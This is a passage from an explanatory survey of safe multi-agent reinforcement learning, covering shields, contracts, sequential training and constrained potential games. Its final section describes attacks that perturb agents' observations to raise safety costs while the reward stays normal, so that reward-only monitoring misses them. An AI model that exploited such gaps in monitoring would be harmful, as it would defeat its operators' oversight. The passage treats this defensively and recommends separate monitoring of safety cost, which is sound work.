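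Brorholt and colleagues' main example is a line of ten cars. The environment drives the front car, and each of the other nine has to stay between 0 and 200 metres behind the car ahead. A car in the middle cannot guarantee this alone. If the car behind hits it, both cars stop and lose control, so the middle car can no longer avoid a collision with the car ahead. They therefore number the cars from the back. Car 1 has no car behind it, so its shield needs no assumption. Car 2's shield assumes that car 1 will not hit it, and each shield further up the line makes the same assumption about the car behind.

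If car 3 had no shield, cars 4 to 9 would lose their guarantees, but cars 1 and 2 would keep theirs, which rely only on cars further back. In a partly shielded group, which agents keep their guarantees therefore depends on the unshielded agent's position in the order.

Splitting the problem greatly reduces computation. Brorholt and colleagues stopped computing a central shield for three cars after 12 hours, when it was less than 3 per cent complete. When they reduced the maximum distance from 200 metres to 50, the central shield took 78 minutes and the individual ones took 3 seconds. At the full 200 metres, one individual shield took 6.5 seconds, and all nine cars could use copies of it. However, people have to find suitable properties by hand, which Brorholt and colleagues call an art.

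### The danger of circular assumptions

The order of the agents prevents two shields from relying on each other to avoid a crash. Without it, vehicle A's shield could let A go on the assumption that B will prevent a crash, while B's shield lets B go on the assumption that A will. Each shield would be correct if its assumption were true, but both vehicles go and crash.

However, a fixed order does not suit every task. For example, two warehouse robots may each have to make way whenever the other is carrying a shelf. The contract method in *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding* lets agents rely on each other, and avoids the error by checking all the rules at once.

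A contract gives each agent one rule in temporal logic. The algorithm works backwards to find a winning region, as it does for a single shield, but here each agent needs its own list of allowed actions. The algorithm keeps a state only if it can choose these lists so that every combination of actions from them leads to another state in the region. The contract passes if the starting state is in the region and the rules together imply the team's safety requirement. At the junction, lists that let both vehicles go would fail because both could then go at once.

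This check uses a model of the whole team and every agent's rule, so it loses much of the saving that Brorholt and colleagues achieved. The experiments covered six tasks, each with two or three learning agents.

Before training, a search examined up to 12,001 contracts for a task and approved up to 390. During training, the team tries the approved contracts and increasingly uses those that have recently earned the highest return. It changes contracts only between episodes, so the safety guarantee holds throughout. The team can reach the best safe policy only if an approved contract permits it, and no theorem guarantees that the team will settle on that contract.

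In one task, two agents stand on plates to hold doors open while a third, the runner, goes through the doors to a goal. The runner must always have a way back. A shield that assumes nothing about the other agents has to consider that one might step off its plate, so it keeps the runner out of the doorways. If a contract requires the other two to stay on their plates, the runner can go through. The search considered only two contracts for this task, so the designers probably supplied most of the solution.

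On the three tasks where ordinary individual shields existed, contracts raised the reward of independent PPO close to that of a centrally controlled, shielded PPO. Ordinary individual shields were impossible on the warehouse task and a routing task. Apart from the initial search, training with contracts took about as long as training with ordinary shields.

### Training the agents in order

Shields can also keep an agent's environment from changing while it trains. In the line of cars, they prevent a car from being hit from behind, so what it experiences depends only on the cars ahead. Brorholt and colleagues therefore train the cars one at a time from the front, the reverse of the order used for the shields. Every policy that affects a car is final before that car starts learning, so it trains in the same environment it will face later.

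If each car finds the only policy that minimises its own cost, the result is Pareto optimal, meaning that no change can benefit one car without harming another. Changing the policy of the first car to train would raise that car's cost. If that policy stays fixed, changing the second car's policy would raise the second car's cost, and so on. The result may still be poor for the team. For example, a front car that brakes and accelerates hard to stay close to its leader makes driving harder for every car behind it.

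The cost in this task was the total distance between cars, so lower was better. Shielded cars that acted at random averaged a cost of 71,871, and training them in order reduced this to 26,435. Multi-agent PPO without shields had a large penalty for unsafe states, and its cost often exceeded 100,000. Its best policy reached 16,854, but the cars drove so close together that they risked a crash. On a second task, a network of ten chemical storage units, training in order reached a cost of 172, compared with 291 for the best unshielded PPO policy.

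These figures do not show how much PPO itself would gain from the shields, because the shielded agents used a different learning algorithm. When that algorithm controlled all the shielded cars centrally, it barely did better than random actions. Learning one car at a time therefore probably accounts for much of the improvement.

### Agents with different rewards

A shield's guarantee does not depend on what the agents are trying to achieve. A limit on expected cost is harder to enforce when agents have different rewards, because each one's best policy depends on what the others choose. Alatur, He and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Learning Nash Policies in Constrained Markov Potential Games*, prove results for games in which a single function Φ, the potential, tracks every agent's incentives:

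Ji(π′i, π₋i) − Ji(πi, π₋i) = Φ(π′i, π₋i) − Φ(πi, π₋i)

π₋i denotes the policies of all agents except i. If one agent changes its policy, Φ changes by the same amount as that agent's own return. In a cooperative game, Φ is the shared return. Games in which drivers choose between roads that may become congested also have a potential, even though each driver wants only to shorten their own journey.

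The goal is a constrained Nash policy, a feasible joint policy in which no agent can gain by changing only its own policy while keeping the joint policy feasible. A feasible policy that maximises the potential Φ has this property, because any such gain would raise Φ. The agents usually do not know Φ, but a learned multiplier λ seems to remove the need to know it, because subtracting λ times the cost from every agent's reward leaves an unconstrained game that also has a potential.

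### Why the multiplier can fail

Alatur and colleagues prove that this approach can fail even in a cooperative game with two agents and one state. In driving terms, suppose two vehicles each choose to drive slowly or fast. Their shared reward is 3 if both are slow, 4 if both are fast and 2 if they differ. Driving fast together has a cost of 1, and the cost limit is 0.5.

With multiplier λ, driving fast together is worth 4 − λ. The best response is therefore for both vehicles always to drive fast if λ is below 1, and always to drive slowly if it is above 1. At λ = 1 the two are equally good, and the Lagrangian's maximum is 3.5, its lowest value over all multipliers. Independent policies can achieve at most 3.09 within the limit, when each vehicle drives fast with probability 0.71, so strong duality, which requires the two values to be equal, does not hold. One of the solutions at λ = 1 is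 also unsafe, since always driving fast incurs twice the permitted cost.

The vehicles could gain the difference of 0.41 by sharing a coin flip. If both drove fast on heads and slowly on tails, they would earn 3.5 at a cost of exactly 0.5. Strong duality holds for one agent because a single agent controlling both vehicles could coordinate them this way, whereas vehicles that choose independently cannot, as in the example of the two lanes.

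An ordinary multiplier would not settle at the 3.09 policy either. In Stooke and colleagues' spring equation, friction near this policy is about −1.41 in the direction where both vehicles drive fast more often, so oscillations grow. A proportional term with a strength above 1.41 would make the friction positive and stabilise this particular game. This may help explain why multipliers have often worked in practice. Alatur and colleagues acknowledge good experimental results in cooperative games, but those results had no guarantee.

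They also show the problem on a 4-by-4 grid, where two agents must keep their expected number of collisions below 0.1. Under one of the policies that solve the multiplier problem, the agents collide in every episode.

### Taking turns

To restore convergence, Alatur and colleagues let only one agent change its policy at a time. The agents start from a feasible joint policy. In each round, every agent computes its best feasible policy, assuming the others don't change theirs. This is a single-agent problem, so a multiplier works again. Only the agent with the largest gain then adopts its new policy, and the procedure stops when no agent can gain more than ε/2.

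Safety depends on the rule that only one agent changes its policy at a time. Suppose both vehicles drive fast half the time, at an expected cost of 0.25. If B's policy stays fixed, A's best feasible policy is always to drive fast, which raises the expected cost to exactly 0.5. The same is true for B if A's policy stays fixed. If both switched at once, the cost would be 1.

Every accepted change raises Φ by more than ε/2. With n agents, episodes of H steps and rewards between 0 and 1, Φ can rise by at most nH in total, so the procedure ends within 2nH/ε rounds. For two agents, six steps and ε = 0.1, that is at most 240 rounds. On the grid, the procedure found policies with a collision probability of 0.1, which the limit allows.

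The result is an ε-approximate constrained Nash policy, in which no agent can gain more than ε by making a feasible change on its own. It may not be the best such policy. In the driving example, A switches to driving fast all the time while B still drives fast half the time. Neither can then improve alone, and they earn 3.00 instead of 3.09.

The proof for known environments requires a feasible start and a solver that always returns feasible policies. If the solver allows even small violations, the procedure may get stuck at an infeasible policy. When the agents must learn how the environment behaves, the guarantee also requires a Slater condition, meaning that each agent must be able to bring the cost strictly below the limit on its own, whatever policies the others use.

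This condition is very strict. Suppose three vehicles, A, B and C, share one cost for collisions. If B and C always drive into each other, nothing A does can reduce the cost, so the condition fails. Learning also takes many samples. Halving ε multiplies the bound on the number of samples by about 8 if the agents can query a simulator in any state, and by about 32 if they have to explore safely by running their policies.

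### Learning at the same time

Taking turns requires coordination, which competing companies may be unable or unwilling to arrange. *Independent Learning in Constrained Markov Potential Games* (Jordan, Barakat and He, 2024) lets all agents learn at once. Each agent observes the shared state, its own actions and rewards, and the cost, but not the other agents' actions or policies.

Their method is a proximal update, which penalises the squared distance between the old and new joint policies. It adds this penalty to both the objective and the cost constraint. With a strong enough penalty, each update becomes a convex problem with only one solution, so the agents cannot choose different solutions.

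Suppose the two vehicles again start by driving fast half the time, and the penalty is twice the sum of the squared changes in their probabilities. The update then raises both probabilities to about 0.64, which gives an expected cost of 0.42. This is below the limit even though both vehicles have changed their policies, because the penalty accounts for the rest of the allowance. Repeating the update brings both probabilities towards 0.71, the best independent policy in this game.

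The agents can compute such an update separately, because the squared distance is a sum with one term for each agent and each agent's gradient of Φ equals the gradient of its own return. Jordan and colleagues solve each update approximately, with a method that switches between improving the objective and reducing the cost.

Jordan and colleagues prove that the agents converge to an approximate constrained Nash policy, and that the number of samples needed grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, a potential, and technical conditions on the constraint. All agents must also share the same cost; individual costs are left to future work. They tested the method on two small models, of a pollution tax and an energy market.

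Neither convergence theorem covers PPO with neural networks. Both require all agents to follow the prescribed method, so their guarantees don't apply if an agent learns differently. Many competitive games have no potential. For general constrained games, Jordan and colleagues cite 2022 work by Chen and colleagues that uses a multiplier to learn correlated equilibria. In these equilibria, agents may coordinate through a shared random signal, like the coin in the driving example.

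### When some agents receive false observations

An agent's behaviour can also change after training. Zhu, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, study teams in which an attacker makes small, bounded changes to what some agents observe. The policies stay the same, but an affected agent acts as if it were in a different state. For its teammates, this has the same effect as a change of policy.

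Zhu and colleagues tested their disturbances against several leading algorithms for safe multi-agent learning on a range of tasks. The disturbances raised the safety cost substantially more than earlier attacks did, while the team's reward stayed close to normal. An operator who monitors only the reward could therefore miss the problem, so the safety cost needs separate monitoring.

They also prove an upper limit on the added cost. This limit grows in proportion to the size of the disturbance and to the square of the number of affected agents. Mistakes by several agents can combine in this way at the junction, where B can still wait if only A wrongly believes that the road is clear, but they crash if both believe it.

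Unaffected agents can sometimes compensate, as a driver does by braking when another car pulls out. Zhu and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, some response cancels a small increase in cost, but a trained policy might not choose it.

If a disturbance has a known maximum size, a blocking shield can account for it by adding a margin, as it does for an inaccurate gauge on the water tank. This protects the team if every agent's shield includes the same margin, but it leaves the agents fewer actions.
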